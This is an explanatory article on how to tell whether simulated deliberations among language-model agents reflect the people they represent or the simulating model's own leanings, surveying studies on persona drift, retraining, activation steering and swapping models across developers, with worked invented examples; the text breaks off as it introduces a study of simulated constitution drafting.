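# How to tell whether a simulated deliberation reflects people or the values of the model running it

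## Simulated deliberation and the mark a model's values can leave on it

In a simulated deliberation, language-model agents discuss a question and reach individual or collective positions. A language model is a program, of the kind behind ChatGPT, that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model that produces what every agent says is called the simulating model. Each agent works from a persona, a description of the person it speaks for, such as a retired nurse in Ohio who votes Republican and has two grown children. Some practitioners see these simulations as a way to train facilitators or prepare for a real public meeting. Others hope to estimate what a population would come to think about a question if its members had the time and information to work it through.

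Opinion polls are a weak guide to what people would conclude after deliberating, since many respondents have given the issue little thought before the interviewer raises it. Mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies, are a better guide because a small group of randomly selected people learns about an issue and discusses it before deciding. But they are slow and expensive. A simulation could be faster and cheaper, though a single model writes all the parts, which is a problem human groups do not have. If that model leans toward one answer, the group's conclusion may reflect that leaning rather than the views of the people the agents represent.

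### From an idealised deliberation to a simulated one

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the most ambitious proposal based on what people would value on reflection. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", mainly where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would do what existing humans would want if they had its knowledge, could weigh arguments at its speed, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things.

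Yudkowsky insisted that the extrapolation include how people affect one another, because nobody grows up in isolation and he expected social forces to help make people nicer. Interviewing idealised individuals separately would leave out these effects, so the extrapolation needs something like a discussion. He also denied that agreement amounts to a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%.

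In March 2023 Jan Leike published *A proposal for importing society's values* in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. It proposed a first step toward CEV with language models. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time but presented the idea as his own, not as company policy. He noted that chatbots already face questions on which reasonable people with the same information disagree, such as what to tell a user who asks about abortion, and that technology companies mostly settle these questions by themselves. An assembly could write general principles for a model, but it could not judge the millions of individual cases that training involves, because a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leike wanted preliminary answers within minutes, as a cheap approximation to human decisions and not as a replacement for them.

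The procedure has four steps. The developers first collect value-laden questions, such as borderline cases under a content policy. They then hire people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the discussions. Third, they train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two on that person's upbringing, political leanings and moral convictions. Leike preferred this description to demographic data because people within one demographic group often disagree. Finally, copies of the trained model, each given a different background, simulate the discussion of a new question, and a vote or negotiated compromise produces the answer.

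Leike thought the standard training metric was a poor test of the imitation, since it mostly rewards matching phrasing. He suggested asking the original participants how well the model represents them. He thought that comparing the model's decisions with those of real mini-publics came closest to testing what matters, but this was also the most expensive check. He wanted such checks to continue once the system was running, using the backgrounds of real people who could hold the same deliberation themselves.

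The design therefore uses human evidence in both the recordings and the checks. A designer who gives personas to an off-the-shelf model without using either has to rely on the model for everything the personas leave out.

The proposal also falls well short of CEV, because it aims at the values people hold now, whereas CEV requires simulating people who revise their views as they learn. Leike counted this among the hard technical problems. In the meantime, he proposed waiting until real people change their minds and then recording new deliberations. He also thought it would be difficult to make the simulated participants cleverer without altering their values, because education tends to change what people value. This makes the result hard to check, since a new conclusion from a better-informed simulated participant may be the one the real person would have reached, or only one that the model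 tends to produce.

### Where the model's leanings can enter

In a typical simulated deliberation, the designers sample personas, give the agents information, let them discuss, record their positions and aggregate these into a result. The leanings of the model running the simulation can influence each step.

Every persona is incomplete. An age, an occupation and a home state do not determine what someone thinks about organ donation, so the model has to supply the opinion. It may draw on what it has learned about similar people, and it may also fall back on its default position, which is the answer it gives with no persona or a neutral one.

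A model that writes the briefing can influence the information step, because it determines which arguments appear and how much space each one gets. Leike suggested an AI-written overview in the style of Wikipedia, as neutral as possible and with the scientific uncertainties included, but he conceded that Wikipedia itself isn't fully neutral.

During the discussion, each agent reads what the others have written, all of which comes from the same model. Real groups usually include someone who refuses to change position, but whether a simulated group does depends on the model, and there is experimental evidence that agents drift toward the model's default position as the conversation goes on. Designers can also make simulated participants more willing to compromise than their human counterparts. Leike saw an advantage in this but noted that it would make the simulation less faithful.

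The form of the question used to record positions can by itself shift the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes labelled A and B. When the models had no firm preference, OpenAI's GPT-4o often picked A whichever outcome stood there, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. The researchers read this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose, and averaged over both orders to remove the effect. If a designer always printed the status quo as option A, GPT-4o would therefore show some extra support for it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet some extra opposition, though neither shift would reflect a political value.

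The result also depends heavily on the aggregation rule. A simple vote tends to neglect a minority with intense views. Quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on the same issue uses more of a participant's credits, gives such a minority a better chance of influencing the result. At this stage, the designers' choice of rule matters more than the model's leanings, but those leanings affect the result again if the designers ask the model to write the group's closing statement.

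### A citizen assembly that never meets

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 language models and found, among other things, political biases that they considered undesirable. They then tried to overwrite one model's preferences with those of a simulated citizen assembly.

The researchers built their simulated citizens from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, which supplied age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. For each question, they gave six of these profiles to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each simulated citizen voted for one of two outcomes, and the share of votes became the training target. If four of the six preferred the first outcome, its target probability was about 67%. The researchers did this for 12,746 questions and used four fifths of them to train a smaller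 model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose each outcome with the probability the votes implied.

The citizens do not discuss anything before they vote. The method creates their profiles and then collects their votes, with no briefing and no second vote. Mazeika and colleagues appeal to the literature on deliberative democracy, but their method is closer to a simulated opinion poll. The lack of discussion makes it a convenient case, because any skew in the votes must come from the profiles, the instructions, the question format or the model.

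Some of the skew comes from the instructions. The census data contain no party affiliation, so the researchers made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal probability. This leaves out independents and makes party unrelated to everything else in the profile, so a rural rancher in Wyoming is as likely to be a Democrat as a social worker in San Francisco. The prompt then told the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats and not to assume moderate views for Republicans. Both instructions would tend to move the votes to the right. Perhaps the researchers meant to offset a known lean to the left. Either way, this effect comes from the prompt and would also apply to a different model given the same prompt.

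Six votes per question is also a small sample. If the simulated population were evenly divided on a question, six independent voters would still split 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time. These chance errors largely average out in training over thousands of questions, but the vote share on any single question is only a rough estimate.

After training, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on the held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This figure measures how well one Llama model learned to reproduce the votes of another. No person voted on these questions, so it cannot show whether the assembly resembles the American public. Mazeika and colleagues also report that political bias visibly declined on a chart that places models next to well-known politicians. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also generated the politicians' positions, so the same model supplied both the training target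 and the reference points for judging the improvement.

### The parts of an outcome

It helps to split the result of a simulation into parts. For each question, and for one run with one model:

**outcome = human result + shared skew + model-specific skew + run noise**

In an invented example, a city wants to know whether its residents would support a charge for driving into the centre. A real assembly deliberates, and 48% of its members end up in favour. Three language models, A, B and C, each simulate the assembly many times, and their average results are 62%, 58% and 54%. One run with model A ends at 65%, which breaks down as follows.

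| Part | What it is | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Human result | What the human group in question concludes | 48 |
| Shared skew | What all the compared models have in common: their average (58) minus the human result (48) | +10 |
| Model-specific skew | How far model A departs from the average of the compared models: 62 minus 58 | +4 |
| Run noise | How far this run departs from model A's own average: 65 minus 62 | +3 |
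| Outcome | The sum | 65 |

For an idealised deliberation of the CEV kind nobody has observed the first number. The equation still holds, with an unknown in first place.

The two skews depend on which models are compared. Suppose the city adds a model D that averages 70%. The average of the four models is now 61%, the shared skew grows to 13 points, and model A's specific skew shrinks to 1 point, although model A's behavior hasn't changed. There is reason to expect a considerable shared skew, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable models in their 2025 study had more similar preferences, even across model families. They suspect that overlapping training data are the cause, but they did not test this.

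Variation between runs can be realistic, since a second assembly from the same city might have ended at 45% or 52%. Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for cases in which even a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. On a question that divides real groups, a simulation that gave the same percentage every time would be suspicious.

The simulation gap is the whole difference between the simulated outcome and the human result. For model A, it is 14 points after averaging out the run noise. The value imprint is only the part of the gap caused by the model's own leanings, and other things can contribute to the gap. Suppose all three models worked from a briefing that failed to mention what the charge would cost night-shift workers, and this omission added 6 points of support in every simulation. Suppose also that "support" always came first on the ballot, and that model A's tendency to pick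 the first option added 1 point. If leanings account for the rest, the value imprint is 7 points, half of the gap. Four of those points are part of the shared skew, and three are part of the model-specific skew.

A small gap proves little either. If the briefing had lowered support by 8 points instead of raising it by 6, model A would have matched the real assembly exactly, even though its leanings still moved the result by 7 points. The arithmetic is also simplified, because it assumes that the effects are separate and add up. A one-sided briefing may have more effect on a model that already leans the same way, and then the shift can't be cleanly divided between the briefing and the model's leanings.

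Four tests try to detect, measure or reduce these effects. The first checks whether the outcome follows the model's known leanings, which tests for the value imprint directly, whether it is in the model-specific skew or the shared skew. The second swaps the simulating model and keeps everything else fixed, which measures the model-specific skew if there are enough repeated runs to average out the noise. The third pools models from different developers into an ensemble to try to cancel the model-specific skew, and the spread among the models indicates how large that skew was. The shared skew remains, because comparing models with each other cannot reveal it. The fourth compares the simulation with a human baseline, the results from real people on the same question. This measures the simulation gap, and averaging that gap over several models and many runs gives an estimate of the shared skew.

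## The case for testing the model's known leanings

To test whether a model's leanings affect a simulated deliberation, researchers can change its leanings on some question and run the deliberation again with the same personas, briefing, discussion rules and ballot. If the group's conclusion changes with the leanings, then the leanings are one of its causes. As in any controlled experiment, the intervention must affect the outcome only through what the researchers meant to change, a condition Xu and Sun (2026) state in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*.

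Researchers can run the test without a human group, so they can apply it even to an idealised deliberation. Unlike swapping or pooling models, it can also detect a leaning that every model shares. Even if all available models favoured road charges, making one model favour them less would lower simulated support, provided the leaning had been raising it.

The simpler form of the test is a correlation. Researchers record a model's default position on, say, a hundred questions, simulate a deliberation on each, and check whether the groups end up higher where the default position is higher. This works with any model, but a third factor can produce the same pattern. Most people think vaccination is necessary for public health, and so do most models, so a simulation that reproduced public opinion perfectly would still end close to the model's default position on that question. Researchers can partly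 address this problem by looking at how agents move during the discussion, instead of only where they end. In the more demanding form of the test, they deliberately change the model and compare its results on the same question before and after.

### Drift toward the neutral agent

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) used both forms. Newer models have superseded the ones it used (GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B), so its design is now more interesting than the size of the effects.

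The researchers chose four topics on which Republicans and Democrats differed sharply in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A language model wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat personas, including each person's stance on the four topics. A third, neutral agent received only the instruction "You are an American", so its answers served as the model's default position. The agents spoke in turn. Before the debate and after each full round, they rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation to avoid influencing it. They ran each debate 40 times with different personas.

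The neutral agent barely moved, while the partisan agents moved toward it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the neutral agent was close to the Democrat position, and the Republican agent moved far from its original position. On illegal immigration, the neutral agent favoured neither side, and both partisan agents moved toward the middle. Most of the change came in the first round.

To check whether the Republican agent was simply outvoted, Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the neutral agent, and the partisans still drifted in the same direction. They also paired Republican agents with each other, so that neither had an opponent to compromise with. These agents became more moderate too, with or without the neutral agent, and Democrats showed a similar pattern. The researchers contrast this with a human experiment by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in which Labour and Conservative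 supporters in England discussed government policy and groups of like-minded people became more polarised.

However, drift alone does not identify the cause. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated people changed their beliefs more readily than humans and were biased toward neutrality. A general pull toward the middle would make two simulated Republicans more moderate on guns whatever the model's own leaning. Drift does not always need a discussion, either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents that never heard one another ended up fairly close to those that did.

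### Retraining the model

Taubenfeld and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B to test whether agents in its simulated debates were drawn toward the model's default position or toward the middle in general. Changing the model's politics should change where the agents move only if they are drawn toward the default position. The researchers started with ten neutrally worded questions about American politics and had a language model write 90 more in the same style. An agent with a partisan background then answered each question 20 times, for a total of 2,000 answers. The researchers trained the model to predict the text of these answers word by word, adjusting only a small set of added weights, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. They then repeated the debates with the original personas.

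The researchers used a setting called *r* to vary the number of trainable weights. In one version, they added a second training stage that taught the model to prefer Republican answers over Democrat ones. The table shows the neutral agent's rating of racism as a problem in the last round of the debate and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Neutral agent's rating of racism (0–10) | MMLU score (%) |
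|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0 |
| Republican answers, *r* = 16 | 5.1 | 57.6 |
| Republican answers, *r* = 64 | 4.3 | 56.3 |
| Republican answers, *r* = 128 | 2.5 | 54.3 |
| Republican answers, *r* = 256 | 1.9 | 48.6 |
| Republican answers plus preference stage, *r* = 8 | 0.4 | 57.0 |

These ratings show that the training moved the default position. Taubenfeld and colleagues also charted whether the personas moved with it. After Republican training, all three agents moved toward the Republican view on all four topics. Even the Democrat agent rated climate change as less serious, so the training did more than improve the model's portrayal of Republicans. Training on Democrat answers moved the agents the other way or left them almost unchanged.

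The charts come from the version with *r* = 256, which lost more than ten points on MMLU, so the debates that matter most for the causal claim used the most damaged model. But damage alone cannot easily explain why the same procedure moved agents in opposite directions depending on the answers it used. The last row of the table also supports the causal claim, because the largest change in the neutral agent's rating came with a loss of only two points.

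### Results with newer models

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of the drift comes from the model and how much from the conversation. They assigned two agents opinions between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree) on a statement, let them argue for five rounds, and measured their opinions after each. They did this with six models and twelve topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. In simplified form, their statistical model of each change of opinion is:

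**change = a × (other agent's opinion − own opinion) + b × (attractor − own opinion) + other biases + noise**

The attractor is the position agents drift toward regardless of their partner's opinion. The researchers estimated it from the conversations and found that it broadly matched the answer the model gave when it had no assigned opinion. On questions with a scientific consensus, the attractors lay near that consensus, while on matters of taste they lay closer to the middle.

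Some of the remaining drift was unrelated to any view on the topic. Llama-3.1-8B strongly tended to agree with whatever statement it received, and Qwen2.5-7B tended to disagree. The researchers could detect this because they also presented each statement in negated form. If an agent agrees both that Bach is the greater composer and that he is not, a preference for Bach or Stravinsky can't explain its answers.

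Brockers and colleagues also retrained one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages about climate change. They made five versions, one for each level of agreement, and the attractor rose with the level of agreement in the training messages. But each agent's assigned opinion matched its training, so either could explain the rise. Comparing agents with the same assigned opinion is more informative. When the researchers told agents to disagree strongly that climate change is an important issue, the version retrained on matching messages had an attractor on the side of disagreement, while the original Mixtral did not.

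For the two more capable models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the influence of the other agent tended to exceed the pull of the topic attractor. This is partly because the pull was small, not because the conversation had a large effect, since these models' opinions changed least overall. Brockers and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to larger reasoning models. Less drift also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller value imprint. The agents in their experiment began with assigned opinions, but with a sparse persona, the model's leaning can enter before the conversation starts.

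*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three-way debates with five other models and used a separate model to score the agents' statements, since self-ratings might be biased. Republican agents again moved toward the neutral agent, which was closer to the Democrats. Pairs of like-minded agents again did not become more extreme. When a neutral agent joined them, however, two Republicans did become more extreme on illegal immigration, as did two Democrats on gun violence and abortion. In Republican pairs, one agent often ignored its persona and argued the opposite side, which would make the pair look more moderate on average without either agent having been persuaded.

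The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of 32 agents with personas based on real people exchanged messages for eight rounds. In the 3,200 groups that discussed political statements, majorities were more likely to move from left to right than from right to left. If models generally lean left, as several studies have found, a pull toward the model's default position should have produced the opposite. El and colleagues think the interaction may amplify biases inherited from the models. Another possibility is that the agents tend to agree with the statements they are given. Agreeing with one of the statements, "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy", is scored as right-leaning, and if most of the statements are like this one, agreeable agents would drift right. Either way, researchers need to know the model's default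 position on each statement they use, because its general reputation for leaning left is too crude for this test.

### The sensitivity slope

Knowing that leanings affect the outcome is less useful than knowing by how much. The sensitivity slope is the distance the simulated outcome moves for each unit by which researchers move the model's default position:

**sensitivity slope = change in simulated outcome ÷ change in default position**

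In the invented city, model A's simulations averaged 62% support for the road charge. Suppose that model A, when told only that it is a resident of the city, supports the charge in 78% of its answers. The city retrains it until this figure falls to 58%, changes nothing else, and repeats the simulations, which now average 57%. The outcome moved 5 points when the default position moved 20, so the slope is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A slope of 0 would mean that the leaning had no effect on the outcome, and a slope of 1 would mean that the outcome moved as much as the leaning did, with no dampening from the personas.

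Variation between runs limits the precision of the slope estimate. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 6 points and the city does 40 runs with each version, the 5-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.38. A larger change in the default position would give a more precise estimate but make unwanted side effects of the training more likely.

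The published work on retraining mostly shows the direction of the effect. The table for racism gives the change in the neutral agent's rating, which is the slope's denominator, but it has no figures for the partisan agents, which the numerator requires. Even with those figures, a single slope might mislead, because the effect could be larger on topics the personas barely cover, or could level off once the model's position becomes extreme. A careful study would therefore report slopes for several questions and several strengths of training.

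### Choosing a neutral point

To get from the slope to the value imprint, the city has to say what the outcome would have been if model A had no leaning. This requires a neutral point, meaning the default position that counts as no leaning at all:

**value imprint = sensitivity slope × (default position − neutral point)**

With a neutral point of 50%, the imprint is 0.25 × (78 − 50) = 7 points, as in the earlier breakdown of model A's result. Other neutral points are just as easy to defend, and they give different imprints for the same experiment.

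| Neutral point | Default position that counts as neutral (invented) | Value imprint |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | 50% | 7 points |
| Residents' answers in an opinion poll | 38% | 10 points |
| Average default position of other models | 70% | 2 points |

Taking the middle of the scale as neutral treats every question as evenly balanced, which makes little sense for "The earth is flat", one of the statements in the study by Brockers and colleagues. An opinion poll is a natural baseline if the city wants to imitate its residents as they are. But the point of deliberating is that people may change their minds, and with a poll as the baseline, a model that shared the residents' misconceptions about traffic would count as neutral. Using the average of other models as the baseline hides any leaning they all share.

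Some researchers invent an issue so that no model brings strong prior views to it. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes a debate in the fictional town of Aldenvale about whether to expand the railway or keep the roads. This is useful for studying how agents influence one another, but a model that favours public transport in general may also favour it in Aldenvale. Models can even prefer one meaningless option to another. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), agents choose between neutral symbols such as O and I, and the theory still needs a term for the model's bias toward one of them. A neutral point for Aldenvale also would not establish one for abortion or gun control.

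It is therefore better to report the slope first and then the imprint under several neutral points. The choice of neutral point matters less when the slope is small. If moving the default position by 20 points changes the outcome by at most half a point, the imprint is small under every neutral point in the table. A steep slope matters even when the model's default position is at the neutral point, because the next version's may not be.

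### Changing only the leanings

Retraining changes more than a model's values. The falling MMLU scores show a loss of general ability, and a model trained on 2,000 partisan answers may also pick up their tone, length and confidence. A retrained agent may therefore persuade the others because it argues more forcefully, not because the model now shares its view.

Researchers can control for much of this. They can retrain the same model toward the opposite position with the same number of answers in the same style, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did with their Democrat version, and calculate the slope from the difference between the two versions. Effects that both versions share, such as lost ability or a more assertive tone, then largely cancel out. Researchers could also train a third version on apolitical answers to measure how far the side effects alone move the outcome.

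Activation steering requires no retraining. While a model generates text, researchers add a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to the next word. They usually build this vector from the difference between activations under two contrasting instructions, and they can adjust its strength. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model that had $100 to divide gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a vector for altruism, so steering can change decisions as well as wording. Steering against altruism had weaker and less regular effects. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar technique shifted models' political answers in several languages. Researchers could use the same methods to measure a sensitivity slope at many strengths.

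But a vector may not do what its name suggests. Xu and Sun built vectors for two rival ethical theories, Kantian deontology, which judges acts by the rule they follow, and act utilitarianism, which judges them by the welfare they produce. They added the vectors to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory. Both vectors changed the two scores in nearly the same way, and at the higher strength between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical. The vectors mostly carried what the two had in common, a request to apply some ethical theory. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, however, worked as intended.

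A researcher who steers a simulated assembly with a "utilitarian" vector may therefore attribute a change in the outcome to utilitarian values, when the agents have only begun to sound more like ethicists. Xu and Sun recommend comparing each vector with one built the same way for its rival. Retraining in both directions also provides this comparison. Steering also has side effects, which *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds to be systematic but very uneven across behaviours. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives the example of a model that had given a reasoned answer about the benefits and risks of AI but, once steered, simply agreed that AI would bring only benefits. Losing that reasoning could by itself change the outcome of a deliberation, because agents respond to each other's reasons.

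### When outsiders cannot retrain the model

Retraining and steering both require a model's weights, which the developers of closed models do not release. Developers could run the test on their own models and publish the slopes. An outside researcher could use an open model as a stand-in, but the effects that Brockers and colleagues measured differed markedly from model to model, so a slope measured on Llama is weak evidence about GPT.

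Instructions are the remaining option, and they can be precise. In the experiments by Xu and Sun, an instruction to apply one ethical theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by at least 0.75 on the 0–1 scale. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) shows that instructions also work in a debate. When researchers told models to emphasise empathy and understanding, the models' use of that value rose by 20–40%, while the structure of the debates stayed much the same. An instruction to weigh consensus as heavily as correctness made all models change their verdicts more often, but GPT remained less flexible than Claude and Gemini, so some of a model's habits evidently survive such instructions.

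Instructing the agents adds a new demand without changing the model's underlying leaning. If a researcher tells every agent to value empathy and the assembly then reaches a more empathetic conclusion, the agents may only be following the instruction. A slope from instructions is best read as a measure of how easily instructions can change the simulation's outcome. For a closed model, researchers should combine this slope with the correlation between default positions and outcomes, and treat the result as weaker evidence than retraining would give.

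### Whether default positions are stable enough to measure

All versions of the test assume that a model has a default position researchers can measure. If its answer depended on the exact wording of the question, researchers would have no stable position to compare with the deliberation's outcome.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared their answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. Large models were reasonably consistent, at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the questions. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, the kind a deliberation is most likely to be about.

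Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, reached a less favourable result. They inferred how five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rank 301 values, first from the models' choices in everyday dilemmas and then from longer answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments. For the longer answers, they assumed that the more important values come first. The rankings from choices and from longer answers correlated only weakly, as did the rankings from longer answers of different lengths. This does not flatly contradict Moore and colleagues, who measured whether a model supports or opposes something. Nair and Wang measured a detailed ranking of values with smaller models, and the order of arguments may be a poor guide to what a model favours. A deliberation that ends in a vote depends mainly on support and opposition, so Moore and colleagues' result is more relevant to it.

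The language and format used to measure a model's leanings matter. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found the most libertarian-left answers in English, so an English questionnaire would be a poor guide to a simulation in another language. Researchers should measure the model's default position in the simulation's language, using its final ballot and averaging over several paraphrases. They should also measure it after the model has written an open-ended answer about as long as an agent's contribution to the debate.

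Random error in the measured default positions is a particular problem for the correlational form, because it makes the estimated slope too small. If only 60% of the variation in measured default positions is real, a true slope of 0.25 will appear as 0.15. A weak correlation may therefore come from an unreliable questionnaire, and researchers should rule this out before concluding that the model's leanings had little effect.

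## The case for swapping and pooling models from different developers

An outside researcher who cannot retrain a closed model can still swap it for another developer's model and rerun the deliberation with the same personas, briefing, discussion rules and ballot. Every run then simulates the same people, so if the group's conclusion changes, those people cannot be the cause. The test requires no human participants, no access to the models' weights and no decision about which default position counts as neutral.

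Swapping models also sets a minimum for the largest error among them. In the invented city, model A's simulations average 62% support for the road charge and model C's average 54%, so at least one of the two must be wrong by 4 points or more, whatever a real assembly would decide. In general, the minimum is half the gap between the highest and lowest results, and it applies even when the simulations are meant to match an idealised deliberation that nobody can observe. Agreement between models doesn't set a maximum error, because they can all be far off. The six models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* each missed Korean survey results by an average of between 23 and 31 points.

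The comparison doesn't show which model is wrong or why. A weak model may lose track of personas that a stronger one portrays well, in which case the difference between them mostly reflects skill rather than values.

### What a sound swap holds fixed

The language model that speaks for the agents in a simulation often does other tasks too, such as writing the personas and briefing, drafting the closing statement or scoring the transcript. To measure the effect of changing only the model that speaks for the agents, researchers should produce the personas and briefing once, give the same texts to every model, and keep the same scorer throughout. If they change the model for every task at once, they learn how much the choice of model matters overall, but not which tasks account for the difference.

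Sampling settings and speaking order also need to match across models. Bandaru and colleagues tested all six possible orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Order significantly changed average attitudes on three of four topics. The effect appeared mainly in the early rounds, when all agents leaned toward the first partisan speaker's party. Each model should therefore use the same order, or the same set of shuffled orders.

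Each model needs several runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much models' test scores depend on prompt wording, used one run for each combination of item and wording, and explains that variation between runs therefore cannot be estimated separately. That may be a minor problem for short answers with little randomness, but in a deliberation one unusual early remark can change the rest of the discussion.

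Researchers also need at least two models from each developer. With only one, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the developer's data and training methods or from that particular version. If versions from the same developer differ as much as models from different developers, the next update could overturn the result.

Finally, they should choose the main outcome before the first run. A deliberation produces many outcomes, including a vote share, the number of people who changed their minds and a closing statement. Someone who compares 20 outcomes at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to differ by chance. For the city, the obvious choice is the final vote share, and they should also state how large a difference would matter.

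### Separating developers, models and runs

Suppose the city obtains two models from each of three developers, P, Q and R, and simulates its assembly four times with each model.

| Developer | Model | Support in each run (%) | Model average | Developer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 61, 54, 68, 65 | 62 | 66 |
| P | D | 66, 78, 65, 71 | 70 | 66 |
| Q | B | 62, 51, 56, 63 | 58 | 59 |
| Q | E | 60, 65, 51, 64 | 60 | 59 |
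| R | C | 50, 61, 57, 48 | 54 | 52 |
| R | F | 55, 42, 54, 49 | 50 | 52 |

Run noise is the variation of each model's four results around that model's average. Its variance, averaged across the six models, is 36, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6 points.

The averages for pairs of models from the same developer differ by 8, 2 and 4 points. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so the three variances are 32, 2 and 8, with a mean of 14. But two averages of four runs each would differ somewhat even if the models were identical. This run noise contributes 36 ÷ 4 = 9 to the mean, which leaves 5 for real differences between models.

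The developer averages of 66, 59 and 52 have a variance of 49. Each is the mean of two model averages, so the variance of 14 already counted contributes 14 ÷ 2 = 7 of this. The remaining 42 is the estimated variance between developers.

Of the variance, 51% lies between developers, 6% between models from the same developer and 43% between runs. Runs vary enough that comparing models on a single run each could easily mislead the city. If it had run models A and C once each, it might have seen 54% for A and 61% for C, the reverse of their true order.

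The estimate for developers is uncertain because it rests on only three developers, with two models from each. If developers made no difference, the variance of their averages would be about 7. The observed variance is 49, seven times as large, but a ratio of that size would still turn up by chance about 7% of the time. More runs of the same six models would barely help, so the city needs models from more developers.

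*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that label or grade text. Adding items, prompt wordings and repeated runs reduces the random error within one design. The effect of choosing a particular model shrinks only when researchers combine designs that use different models. If they don't, they should report how much the result depends on the choice of model.

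One question is also too few, because a model that is unusually favourable to road charges may be unusually hostile to a new airport. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several qualities. On average, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. This share was 74% for sentiment but 13% for integrity, where most of the variation depended on the model. These were text scores, not simulated votes, but they suggest that no single percentage will describe how much the model matters.

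The city can check whether values explain the differences by correlating the models' default positions with their average results. With only six models, the correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Five models in the same debates

Bandaru and colleagues ran their three-agent political debates with five models (Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5), using the same model for all three agents in each debate. They ran each setup ten times on each of four topics (abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration). Each run had ten rounds plus opening and closing statements. Mistral 7B scored every agent's attitude from 1 to 7.

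Republican agents drifted toward the Democrats in broadly the same way across models. The models differed more in how they played their assigned roles. DeepSeek-R1's agents all had similar scores, whatever their assigned politics. Gemma's neutral agents often took sides, and sometimes held more extreme positions than the partisans. Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen tended to repeat the same arguments, while attitudes fluctuated more with Llama and GPT. Some of GPT's fluctuation may come from its temperature setting, which controls the randomness of the output. GPT ran at its default temperature, while the other four models ran at a low 0.35.

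The researchers also mixed GPT, Gemma and Llama within a debate and tested whether average attitudes differed between each pair of models on each topic. The differences were significant at the 5% level in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all three on illegal immigration but only one on abortion. Six would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Neutral agents did not side with whichever partisan ran on the same model, so sharing a model apparently did not in itself influence them.

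Ten runs per setup are enough to distinguish a large difference between models from run noise, with about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 standard deviations (roughly 8 points in the invented city). However, the study does not separate the variance due to models from the variance due to runs, and if its tests counted each round of a debate as an independent observation, the p-values are too small. Because it includes only one model per developer, it also cannot show whether Google's models in general have trouble staying neutral or only Gemma 7B does.

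### Six model families write constitutions

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, swapped the model in a longer procedure, in which simulated assemblies drafted a bill of rights for an imagined nation of AI agents. A single model played every character in each session: an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, a digital rights expert and a neutral secretary. The debaters proposed articles separately, reacted to the pooled proposals and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on each provision.

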